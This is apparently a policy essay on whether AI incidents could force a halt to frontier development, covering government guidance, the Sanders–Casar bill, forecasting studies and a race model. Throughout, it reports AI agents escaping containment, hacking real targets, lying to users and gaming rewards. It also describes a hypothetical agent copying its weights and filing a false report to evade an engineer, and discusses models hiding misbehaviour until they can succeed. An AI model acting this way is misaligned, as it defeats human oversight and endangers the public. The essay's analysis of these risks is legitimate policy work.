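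Companies are also advised to prepare for worse incidents by looking for any way an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model where nobody is monitoring it. They are advised to have both people and AI systems attack their controls before relying on them, but to use AI for this only if an attack that strays off target couldn't harm critical systems.

The agencies want the company to check that its containment works and strengthen it before work resumes. OpenAI closed the holes it knew about on 6 July and restarted the next day, and its agents soon escaped again. Its restart on 1 October, after teams of agents had spent days attacking its defences, was much closer to what the agencies recommended two weeks later. But a company could meet the agencies' condition with a model that would still break out if it found a gap. Their main condition for restarting concerns containment, although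 they also warn against reinforcing the behaviour.

All of this is voluntary, including notifying the government. Each company sets its own criteria for how severe an incident is, because the agencies leave a common scale for future work. Without one, companies and officials have no agreed point at which an incident is too serious for an ordinary repair and restart.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it has no legal force.

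The accord's method comes from corporate finance, where an outside auditor checks the accounts because shareholders can't inspect them. It treats the incidents as failures of supervision, which is partly right, since OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the June alarm. Outside reviewers can also find things a company has missed, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI.

An auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own rules would catch much less. To find the false assumption in the safety case for OpenAI's September run, for example, the auditor would have had to attack the system or hire somebody who could. Even then, the auditor would have had no power under the accord to stop the run.

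That fits Trump's general approach. In June he signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports that his Executive Order 14409 rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out requiring a license before a model is released.

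### Amodei's outline for a law

Amodei published an outline for legislation on 30 November. The law would require developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and give outside experts, called embedded evaluators, access like an employee's. It would slow frontier progress generally and set speed limits against full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a more capable one without people doing the work. Under these limits, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help make a better one. The law would also create a power to block unsafe models.

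Much of this develops the plan in his September essay, which called for embedded evaluators, for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and for coordination with China on safety while the US kept its export controls. The important change is from voluntary commitments to law, since Anthropic's existing embedded evaluators and 14-day wait don't bind its competitors.

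Amodei thinks the danger is that developers move faster than they can find and correct faults. The 2026 incidents are decent evidence for this. One of OpenAI's agents tried to break out of its environment on 8 May, and the company didn't understand what its agents were doing until 20 July, 73 days later, which is about as long as the wait he proposes. Anthropic took much longer in one case. An early Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target in January, and the company didn't report it until September. The wait is meant to give developers time to look for such problems, and both companies might have been quicker if they had been looking.

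The wait would only stop a developer from using a new model to help train its successor. The developer could still start training the successor the next morning with its human researchers and previous models. Even so, *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the industry immediately criticized Amodei's call for a legal speed limit.

### What the Sanders–Casar bill would do

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it three weeks later, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, a term it uses for something much more capable than the "super intelligence" in the agencies' guidance. It would also impose a temporary pause that would stop most of what the frontier companies do, even before any such system existed.

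The pause would cover any system trained with at least 10^25 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two numbers). The secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year. The threshold is low by current standards. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about twice that number. An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, set its threshold ten times as high, at 10^26, and its only purpose was to collect test results that would help Congress decide how to regulate.

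Counting operations is a crude way to find dangerous models, and it would miss the training for persistence that set apart the research model in the Hugging Face attack. But inspectors can estimate the count from a company's hardware and electricity use, and a model can't lower it by recognising that it is being tested. This is a considerable advantage when developers and testers disagree about whether newer models behave better or just recognise tests more often.

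*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would begin at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Until then, The Standard reports, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, or deploy any they hadn't yet released. Read literally, this would stop them from retraining a released model to correct a fault, such as the flattery in GPT-4o. Congress could add an exception for safety work, but would have to word it so that companies couldn't use it for other work.

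Nobody can say how long the pause would last. The Department of Homeland Security took over most of its agencies about three months after Congress created it, but those agencies already had staff. A department of AI would have to hire many of its experts away from the companies it was pausing. A president who wanted to prolong the pause could also leave posts empty.

The bill would first halt frontier development and then license it, up to a ceiling. After the halt, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

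The bill would permanently ban systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's early summary of the bill, used a wider definition that included systems that match people across "a broad range" of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. That definition might have covered models already on sale. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that even under the narrower wording, regulators would have to decide when gains across many abilities make a system illegal.

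Casar told reporters that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, to deceive people, and to modify their own functions. This less noticed part of the bill could matter sooner, because some current models are close to qualifying or may already qualify. Anthropic has treated several of its models as able to help people with basic training make known biological weapons, and Mythos 5 lied to a GitHub user about its malicious code. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and it might have to start with products that millions of people use.

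People who recklessly broke certain provisions of the bill could face fines and up to 20 years in prison. Others could be banned from the industry for ten years. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what they call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution and the loss of its charter. Prosecutors could act before any disaster, so these penalties would deter even a company that had little fear of damages because it expected a disaster to bankrupt it anyway.

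### The elections and the veto

Neither bill has left committee. The Senate version went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. In September, the Associated Press article *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) called the proposal unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had failed to agree on much milder rules. Both bills will expire when that Congress ends in early January.

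Democrats won both chambers in November, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in January, and Gioino (2026) notes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that Sanders will have a Senate majority behind him. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original House sponsor, wants the pause and the ban at the top of the party's agenda on the first day.

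A Democratic majority might not pass this bill. On the day Sanders announced it, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have NIST publish voluntary standards for using agents safely, according to Common Dreams. Ten House members from both parties also asked their leaders that month to speed up pending oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped controlled environments. The incidents clearly prompted some legislators to act, but many of them sought oversight rather than a halt. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies.

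In the Senate, the bill would normally need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Trump would then very probably veto it. He told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and the bill would require the kind of licence that his executive order rules out. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so many Republicans would have to support the bill. Some are worried about AI, and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon attended the same conference on the subject as Sanders, but support is far short of two-thirds. Unless Trump changes his mind, the bill has little chance of becoming law before he leaves office in January 2029. A narrower bill, perhaps one requiring audits or incident reports, has a better chance.

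### Incidents, forecasts and distrust

The bill's sponsors at first relied heavily on the incidents. On 3 September, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office published *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which cited the break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and quoted messages from the agents' board, including "We should obey collective". The office also quoted the three companies' old promises to stop or pause if their safeguards fell behind, and complained that none had taken "meaningful steps" to keep them. That was unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some of its training for two weeks and had held back its largest planned run until a few days before the statement. The sponsors could fairly have said that OpenAI had set the terms of its own pause and was already training again.

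By 23 September the emphasis had shifted to extinction and the chief executives who would otherwise write their own rules. These subjects take up most of the argument in the release that accompanied the bill, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The release mentions hacking in only one sentence, alongside AI's ability to create new viruses and automate AI research.

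Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December, though Gioino notes that only the president can declare one. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that he combined concerns about jobs, privacy, children and democracy with recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email, which he said could be the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns. If AI didn't cause those disruptions, they aren't evidence about frontier development. Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* reports that he also said an OpenAI agent had hacked Australia's health care system. He seems to have meant the agent that overstepped on Medicare's statistics portal, a much smaller incident.

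He said his greatest concern, based on experts' warnings, was the future of the human race. He cited Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. He conceded that their fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry".

Sanders also claimed public support. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Sanders pointed as well to the midterms, in which voters passed 46 of 47 local measures restricting data centres. Landes cites a lower count, about 33 of 45, and attributes the votes mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, which are separate concerns from superintelligence.

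Sanders distrusted the AI companies before the incidents. In June, before the Hugging Face breach, he proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest ones to pay for a sovereign wealth fund. The breach gave him better evidence for a conclusion he was already close to. The permanent ban in his bill concerns systems that don't exist yet, so the case for it has to rest on forecasts rather than on any incident so far. The pause depends much more on the incidents, because it assumes that companies can't be trusted to continue with present models until somebody checks their work.

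### The dispute over a halt

Sanders argues that it is irresponsible to let AI companies make their products more advanced if their leaders admit they are losing control. Some people inside the companies agree, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. He supported the bill because he thought superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Casar often says that AI is less regulated than a food truck, and Sanders compares AI companies to a restaurant that a health department would shut down for making its customers sick.

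The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than he wants. A health department closes only the restaurant with the bad kitchen. To justify closing all of them, it would need to find a common cause, such as a supplier of contaminated meat. The break-ins by several companies' models suggest a common cause, but Mythos 5's much worse record in the UK test suggests that companies' choices matter too.

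Amodei argues against a halt because he thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully people train a model, how well they can see inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He also argues that a careful company at the front can pull its rivals towards better practices, since recruits and customers will ask for them. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The incidents are awkward for his argument because Anthropic was trying to be careful and still failed to notice how reckless Mythos 5 was before outsiders got hurt.

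He gives little explanation of why a halt would be infeasible, beyond the number of actors who could build powerful AI. If that is the obstacle, it also applies to his own proposal. Somebody would have to know which models every developer is training and be able to stop a company that ignored the speed limit, and China would have to accept something similar. A slower pace is easier to agree on than a stop, but governments that could enforce it would have most of what they need to enforce a halt, and the remaining dispute would be about whether a halt is desirable.

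Trump made the argument about competition with China more bluntly in September, saying "Whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead by a lot. Casar says some people in the industry also object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He responded, according to Roll Call, that no other industry is governed by voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't address competition with China.

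The bill calls for agreements abroad and for export controls in the meantime, but these may not be enough to preserve the American lead. AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber ability. A pause that lasted until a new cabinet department was fully staffed and had written its rules could easily take longer than that. The lead might shrink more slowly during a pause, because Chinese developers may learn partly from American models and would have no new ones to copy. But a country that paused alone for a long time would probably lose most of its lead.

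Losing the AI race to an authoritarian state is a serious danger if developers can control what they build, but if they can't, the first country to build a superintelligence hasn't won anything. OpenAI was ahead of nearly everyone in July, and its lead didn't help it notice what its agents were doing. Anyone who cites the race as a reason not to halt therefore has to show first that control is possible. The argument is stronger against a halt in one country than against a halt in both the United States and China, as several critics of the bill have concluded. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, declined to endorse the ban and wants a more measured approach, but he has called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi Jinping. Representative Ro Khanna wants an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. The two countries have so far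 agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

Another objection is that developers learn to make AI safe by using it. OpenAI calls this "iterative deployment" and releases models in stages, correcting them as problems appear. A developer that had stopped in 2024 would not know what OpenAI learned about flattery this way, or what developers learned from incidents in testing, such as OpenAI's faulty rewards and the momentum that Anthropic found in its replays of Mythos 5.

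But a halt to scaling up wouldn't have to end this kind of learning. Anthropic's replays used an existing model, and researchers could spend years studying the models already trained. The objection is stronger against the Sanders–Casar pause, because a company that can't modify a model can't test whether a correction works. Altman and Brockman instead propose "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, which would be raised as safeguards improve. The day after they published this proposal, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model that it couldn't withdraw if people discovered a dangerous fault.

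## Whether an incident can force a halt and still be recoverable

The incidents of 2026 led to pauses, voluntary guidance and a bill with little chance of becoming law. A more severe incident might lead to a halt, but if it were severe enough, nobody could be left able to carry out the halt.

### Two thresholds

An AI incident passes the political threshold when its severity makes enough governments willing to stop the training of more capable systems. It passes the recovery threshold when it is so severe that people can no longer stop the systems involved, repair the damage and choose a different course. An incident can force a halt that people are still able to use only if it passes the first threshold but not the second.

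Recovery requires people who can write the order to halt development, inspect the data centres, deal with companies that refuse to comply and talk to rival governments. A severe pandemic could cripple all of this even if most people survived, so an incident can be unrecoverable well short of extinction.

The numbers in this table are invented. Severity runs from 0, when nothing happens, to 100, when everyone dies.

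| Generation of AI | A halt becomes possible at | Recovery fails at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 90 | 50 |
| Second | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| Third | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Fourth | 70 | 45 | None |

An incident of severity 65 is bad enough to bring about a halt in the first two generations, and people can recover from it. In the third, governments would want a halt but could no longer make use of one. In the fourth, people can't recover from the incident, and it still doesn't persuade governments to stop.

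The recovery threshold falls in this example because systems become harder to stop and people depend on them more. Suppose first-generation agents answer a port's email and third-generation agents schedule its cranes. By then the staff who used to do the scheduling have left, so switching off a misbehaving agent closes the port.

The political threshold rises partly because people get used to incidents. Dependence on agents also raises it, though less directly. A halt to training would leave the port's existing agents running, but a business that relies on agents will usually want better ones, and so will its investors.

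Neither trend is certain. Repeated incidents might exhaust the public's patience, which would lower the political threshold. Ports could keep people who know how to run the cranes, which would raise the recovery threshold. If these changes lowered the political threshold by 15 points in the third generation and raised the recovery threshold by 10, the gap would be 25 points again.

### Why the warnings may stop, or come too late

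The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2022 that more capable systems may give fewer warnings. A weak system that pursues something its developer doesn't want will often get caught, because it attempts things it can't do and fails to notice that it is being watched. A more capable system might realize that misbehaving now would only get it retrained, and behave well until it had a good chance of succeeding. The number of incidents could then fall while the danger rose, and developers would probably report this as progress.

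The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* takes the more extreme position that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy first attempt, so any disaster that people survive will almost certainly come from a much weaker system. It also argues that harm does not rise in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, so there may be no stage at which systems are alarming enough to make people halt development but still too weak to be dangerous.

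The supplement adds that people get used to each step. Around 2010, some argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Both have since happened in laboratory tests, usually in contrived situations and only some of the time, and most people were unconcerned. Each later attempt can be slightly more competent than the last and still seem familiar.

Even a warning that people notice is of limited use if nobody can learn from it. The supplement contrasts AI incidents with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to find the probable cause, damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line in a cabin full of pure oxygen, and they fixed it. The supplement argues that AI developers just retrain a model until the bad behaviour is rare. This criticism, from August 2025, now looks a little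 unfair, because OpenAI did find training tasks that had rewarded similar behaviour after the Hugging Face breach. However, it hasn't shown that removing those rewards would stop the behaviour.

A strong warning may also come too late for recovery. Suppose an official says she will support a halt once an AI system seizes a data centre. To keep control of the building, the system would have to defeat the security there and stop people from cutting the power, and it would probably have put copies of itself elsewhere. A system that could do all this might already be impossible to stop, even if it had not yet hurt anyone.

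This worry doesn't apply to every disaster. If a company put an AI system in charge of a chemical plant, one bad decision could kill thousands of people, and the operators could still switch the system off. The disaster would look like an industrial accident, though, and the obvious remedy would be to keep AI out of chemical plants. Disasters that people can easily recover from tend to be poor evidence against frontier development, and the ones that would be good evidence tend to involve systems that are hard to stop. Whether the gap exists depends largely on whether this pattern has exceptions.

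### How far a disaster would move sceptics

The best data on how warnings might change minds come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. In April and May 2023, the study brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, and the 11 concerned participants were specialists in the subject.

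The two groups spent eight weeks reading and arguing, and they understood each other's arguments well but still disagreed. The median sceptic's estimate went from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the median concerned participant's went from 25 to 20 per cent.

The researchers also asked the participants what they would believe if certain things happened by 2030. The table gives the median answers to some of these questions.

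| Imagined event | Time per forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage in three days | 10 minutes | 0.25% | 32% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second larger | 10 minutes | 0.32% | 37% |
| The same two disasters | About an hour | 1.3% | 17% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 10 minutes | 0.25% | 20% |
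| The same finding | About an hour | 1.0% | 25% |
| AI, acting on its own, changes or heavily influences an election result | 10 minutes | 1.0% | 20% |

For a scenario in which escalating disasters killed 100,000 people, the sceptics put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe this century at 0.32 per cent in their quick forecasts and 1.3 per cent when they had more time. The second is thirteen times their starting estimate of 0.10 per cent, although it still leaves them nearly 99 per cent confident that no such catastrophe will happen. People who doubt the value of warning shots sometimes claim that the sceptics would move only to 0.25 per cent after these disasters, but that figure is for the single, smaller disaster in the first row.

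Neither question required any deaths. The escalating disasters counted if the first caused $1 billion of damage and the second, within three years, caused $10 billion. A bad software failure could cost that much, so some sceptics may have been imagining something much milder than mass death.

The forecasts also don't measure support for a halt. A sceptic could keep a low estimate of the risk because they expect governments to respond well to a disaster, and many of the sceptics expected society to respond well to early signs of harm. One wrote that the policy response to a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying should be no different from the response to a 25 per cent chance. Someone with that view could support a halt even if their estimate rose only to 1.3 per cent.

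The concerned group's answers to the in-depth question are more encouraging. Their median estimate was 17 per cent if the escalating disasters happened and about 23 per cent if they didn't. The most likely explanation is that they expected disasters on that scale to provoke a serious response in time, which means believing that the gap exists. But their quick forecasts on the same question went the other way, to 37 per cent. With 11 people in the group, a few changes of mind can shift the median a lot.

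Deaths didn't clearly matter more to the sceptics than other kinds of evidence. In the quick forecasts, a stolen election moved them about four times as far as the escalating disasters did. When they had more time, a finding that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown moved them nearly as far. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the sceptics generally distrusted long theoretical arguments but would respond to a real demonstration of dangerous abilities.

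At least one of the study's imagined events may since have happened. One question was whether a developer would disable or destroy a system that had cost at least $10 million after the system sought power, such as by hacking on its own initiative. The median sceptic gave this a 5 per cent chance by 2030. OpenAI deactivated the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which seems to qualify if the model cost that much. But the sceptics had also said that such an event would raise their estimate only to 0.20 per cent, so by their own account one of the most alarming incidents so far should hardly have changed their minds.

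The most informative question for the sceptics was whether other superforecasters would become more worried, while the concerned group cared most about whether leading alignment researchers would become less worried. An incident may therefore have to persuade sceptics indirectly, by first convincing a few people they already trust. So a report by researchers known for warning about AI will probably persuade fewer sceptics than the same report by people who had expected to find nothing.

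Both groups thought it unlikely that by 2030 countries would have enforced an international agreement to stop advancing AI capabilities for at least six months. The median sceptic put the chance at 3 per cent, and the median concerned participant put it at 5 per cent.

### A race in which the size of the disaster cancels out

Changing people's minds may not be enough to halt development if competitors still feel forced to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two players competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any mental work a person can. The first to deploy it pays a cost *I*. The AGI is safe with probability *p*. If it is safe, the first player wins a prize worth *V* and the other gets a share *S* of the prize, where the paper assumes *S* is close to zero. If it isn't, both players each lose *D* in a catastrophe.

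The expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*

A player races when it expects to do better by leading than by following. The expected harm from the catastrophe, (1 − *p*)*D*, is the same in both cases, so it cancels from the comparison. Leading is better whenever *V* is greater than *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*p*), whatever the size of *D*. A player who expects its rival to deploy an unsafe system anyway gains no protection by holding back.

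As an invented example, let *I* be 1, *S* be 0 and *p* be one half. Each player will then race for any prize worth more than 2, whatever the value of *D*. But if *D* is 10, deploying has a positive expected value only when the prize is worth more than 12. If *D* is 100, the prize has to be worth more than 102. The paper calls the range between 2 and this higher threshold the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. A warning shot that only convinces people that an AI disaster would be terrible therefore doesn't change which prizes the players race for.

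The result depends on several assumptions, and an incident could change some of them. The most important is that the rival will certainly deploy. With a prize of 8 and a *D* of 10, leading is worth −2 and following −5, so each country races. Both would get 0 if neither deployed, but the model doesn't include that option. If *D* rises to 100, leading is worth −47 and following −50. Leading is still better by 3, but the leader would now gain 47 from a joint stop instead of 2. A frightening incident may therefore give both countries a much stronger reason to stop together without making either more likely to stop alone.

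The paper itself describes a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players choose whether to race at all. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. The paper argues that the AGI race is already under way, so each player now takes the other's acceleration for granted. Companies and governments do often talk this way, but a verified agreement would change what each player expects of the other, and an incident might lead them to negotiate one.

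The chance of safety, *p*, also remains in the formula. If an incident convinced both players that *p* was one tenth instead of one half, they would race only for a prize worth more than 10, up from 2. Evidence that developers can't control their systems can therefore slow the race even when evidence about the size of the disaster can't. The effect may be small, because someone who thinks AGI is worth 1,000 would race in either case.

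In the model, the chance of a safe system rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly, at a rate the players can't change. If a developer repaired a dangerous behaviour and it came back in the next system, that would suggest the rate was lower than people had assumed. A one-off failure is much weaker evidence about the rate, because the developer hasn't yet tried to fix it.

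Warnings can also backfire. Suppose each player thinks its own system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent. Each then has an extra reason to get there first, which grows with *D*. With *D* at 5, the minimum prize that makes racing worthwhile falls from 2 to 1. With *D* at 10, it falls to zero, so each player would race even for no prize. An accident at one company could easily have this effect on the others, each of which may conclude that it had better win. Similar accidents at several companies would be more useful, because they would undermine each company's belief that its own system is safer.

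Finally, in the model, coming second is worth almost nothing. Several AI companies now share the market, and the ones behind still make money. If the loser got a quarter of the prize, the racing threshold in the first example would double to 4, and if it got half, it would have no reason to race. Future systems might give one winner much more power than the leader has today, but nobody has shown that they will.

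According to the paper, a leader that can verify that its rival is far behind can wait and work on safety. Once both are close to AGI, the same kind of information could set off a sprint, because a player that sees it is about to lose may deploy whatever it has. An incident that led to inspections early on would therefore be more useful than an equally shocking one at that stage.

### Uneven abilities and failed attempts

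The argument that dangerous systems won't give warnings assumes they will be good at everything at once, but today's systems aren't. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were skilled enough to find unknown flaws in software, but they also spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist.

A system with such uneven abilities could plausibly attempt something very serious and fail. It might break out of its developer's network but be unable to pay for the computers it needed, or copy its weights but leave an obvious record. Developers also replace their models every few months, and a successor could have different goals, so a model might not have time to wait for a better chance of success.

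Many failed attempts by different models would give people more chances to respond before one succeeded. A system that understands its own weaknesses might give them fewer chances, because it could avoid the tasks it would fail. And if a system lacks only one ability it needs, a small improvement could take it from failure to success. Uneven abilities make a serious but recoverable incident more likely, but they don't determine how long such incidents will remain recoverable.

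### When the cause matters more than the death toll

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 caused no immediate deaths and released very little radiation. About 140,000 people left the area anyway, and utilities cancelled many planned reactors in the following years, partly because new safety rules had made them more expensive. Nobody doubted that the plant was at fault. COVID-19 killed millions, but disagreement about its origin has helped delay action on the research that might have caused it.

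For a halt, though, countries have to act together. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to two international treaties within five months. The fallout had crossed borders, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts who could draft a treaty and the trust of both sides in the Cold War. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 had the same top severity rating but led only to a non-binding plan. Even the Chernobyl treaties were fairly limited. They required countries to warn each other about accidents and set out how they could help one another, but they didn't close any reactors.

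A closer precedent for stopping research is the US funding pause on gain-of-function experiments, which give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The pause followed three accidents, none of which killed anyone. In June 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) admitted that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax. In July, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom. The CDC also disclosed that one of its laboratories had accidentally contaminated a flu sample with a deadly strain of bird flu and sent it to another laboratory.

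That October, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, or easier to spread between mammals through the air. It also asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The pause didn't ban the experiments or bind private or foreign laboratories. Officials later exempted some of the interrupted projects.

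The government ended the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review process. A panel would weigh the risks and benefits of each proposal before the government funded it. The first projects to pass included bird flu experiments of the kind that had started the controversy in 2011.

A government can therefore halt risky research for three years even if no one has died. But none of the three accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment. They showed that even well-run government laboratories make mistakes, and critics had already spent years explaining what could happen if a similar mistake involved an enhanced virus. A group of scientists had called for limits on the work in July. The accidents gave officials a reason to act on a proposal they already had.

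The gain-of-function pause is a less encouraging precedent for a halt to frontier AI. It affected a small number of projects, which the government could stop just by withholding funding. AI companies pay for their own training runs and expect to earn enormous sums from the results. The pause also ended without proof that the work had become safe, because officials decided case-by-case review was enough. A halt to AI development could end the same way, with a panel approving one training run after another.

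### An incident severe enough to persuade and contained enough to survive

The incident most likely to force a halt and still be recoverable would provide very strong evidence and do very little damage. Suppose an AI company uses an agent to maintain the software on its training computers. The agent tries to copy its own weights to a rented server outside the company. Nobody told it to do this, its instructions forbid it, and its job doesn't require it. A limit on outgoing data stops the copy. The company saves the full record, gives it to outside investigators and corrects the training. Afterward, the company finds nothing wrong in its tests.

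In September the company's next, more capable model makes the same attempt by a different route, writing a false maintenance report for the engineer on duty. The engineer notices an odd detail and shuts the model down. When investigators replay the episode, the model usually carries on even after they order it to stop. A second company then searches its records and finds that one of its models has tried something similar.

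In this invented case, the agent had an ordinary job, so the company can't blame a hacking test. It lied to a person, which makes it less plausible that it was only gaming an automated score. Most importantly, it tried again after a repair that had seemed to work, and the second company's discovery makes it unlikely that one firm's faulty training was the cause. The incident is also recoverable, since the model never got out of the company's systems and everyone involved can return to work the next day.

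The 2026 incidents had some of these features, but none had them all. The Hugging Face attack was large and well recorded, but the agents were trying to get a high score in a hacking test, and OpenAI hadn't yet tried to train the behaviour out. OpenAI's September incident was a recurrence under a correct reward, but the agent only asked a chatbot questions. Mythos 5 lied to a real person, but it was also taking a hacking test, and other companies' models behaved much better in the same situation.

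Even the ideal incident could fail to produce a halt. Of the eight criteria for an effective warning shot, being visceral is the one it would meet least well, because a log of blocked network traffic would frighten very few people. It would have to persuade mainly officials and experts. The forecasting study gives some hope that it could, because the sceptics said a finding of self-copying and shutdown evasion would raise their estimate tenfold. But one of them doubted that even this would be very dangerous, partly because people would respond by strengthening their safeguards.

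The company would also say, with some justification, that its safeguards had worked both times. But the second attempt got further than the first and failed only because one engineer was paying attention. An attempt that comes closer to succeeding is better evidence that the safeguards can't be relied on, but it also means the next attempt is more likely to succeed, so the evidence can't get much stronger without the incident becoming more dangerous.

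A more destructive incident would get more attention but might be harder to interpret. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* lists as a possible warning shot an AI system that cuts power to hospitals to balance the load on an electricity grid. The first news reports would describe a blackout. The grid operator might blame the software supplier, who might blame the operator's settings. By the time investigators established what the system had done, most people would have heard several simpler explanations, and the obvious remedy would be a rule that protects hospitals.

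Governments could make a contained incident more likely to force a halt by agreeing in advance on how they would respond. They could agree, for example, that if a model tried to escape, its developer declared the problem fixed and a later model tried again, all leading developers would have to stop training more capable systems until outside researchers could explain the recurrence. Companies would then find it harder to argue afterwards that the incident was a special case. But the rule would also give developers a strong reason not to look for a second attempt, or not to report one, so it would need outside evaluators with access to the developers' records, and legal protection for employees who reported what they saw.

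### Hoping for a disaster, or staging one

People who think a halt is necessary may hope for a disaster that proves them right, but it would kill people, and the purpose of a halt is to prevent such deaths. Nobody can choose how severe a disaster will be, and nobody knows how severe it must be to force a halt or how severe it can get before recovery is impossible. A person who hopes for one that kills ten thousand people cannot rule out one that kills ten million and leaves governments unable to act.

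Nobody can choose the response to an incident, either. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* points out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to. It offers this as a precedent for turning a minor AI disaster into a ban on superintelligence. But officials who already wanted a huge military AI programme could use a disaster the same way, and they might be better placed to do so. The supplement also advises against waiting for a catastrophe.

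Staging an incident would be much worse than hoping for one. A person who secretly arranged for an agent to escape could lose control of it. If the agent stayed contained, investigators would probably discover who had staged the incident, and it would turn out to be misuse. Developers could then dismiss the next real warning as another hoax. Exaggerating a weak result does some of the same damage, because officials who have heard several false alarms will be slower to believe a real warning.

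Openly testing whether a model would try to escape can provide some of the evidence of a real incident without the danger. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model in environments that allowed cheating, for example, nobody had to believe that the bad behaviour arose by itself, and other researchers could criticise the set-up. Such experiments are weaker evidence than a real incident because critics can always say that the researchers created the problem they found. Researchers can partly answer this by using ordinary training and stating beforehand which result would change their minds.

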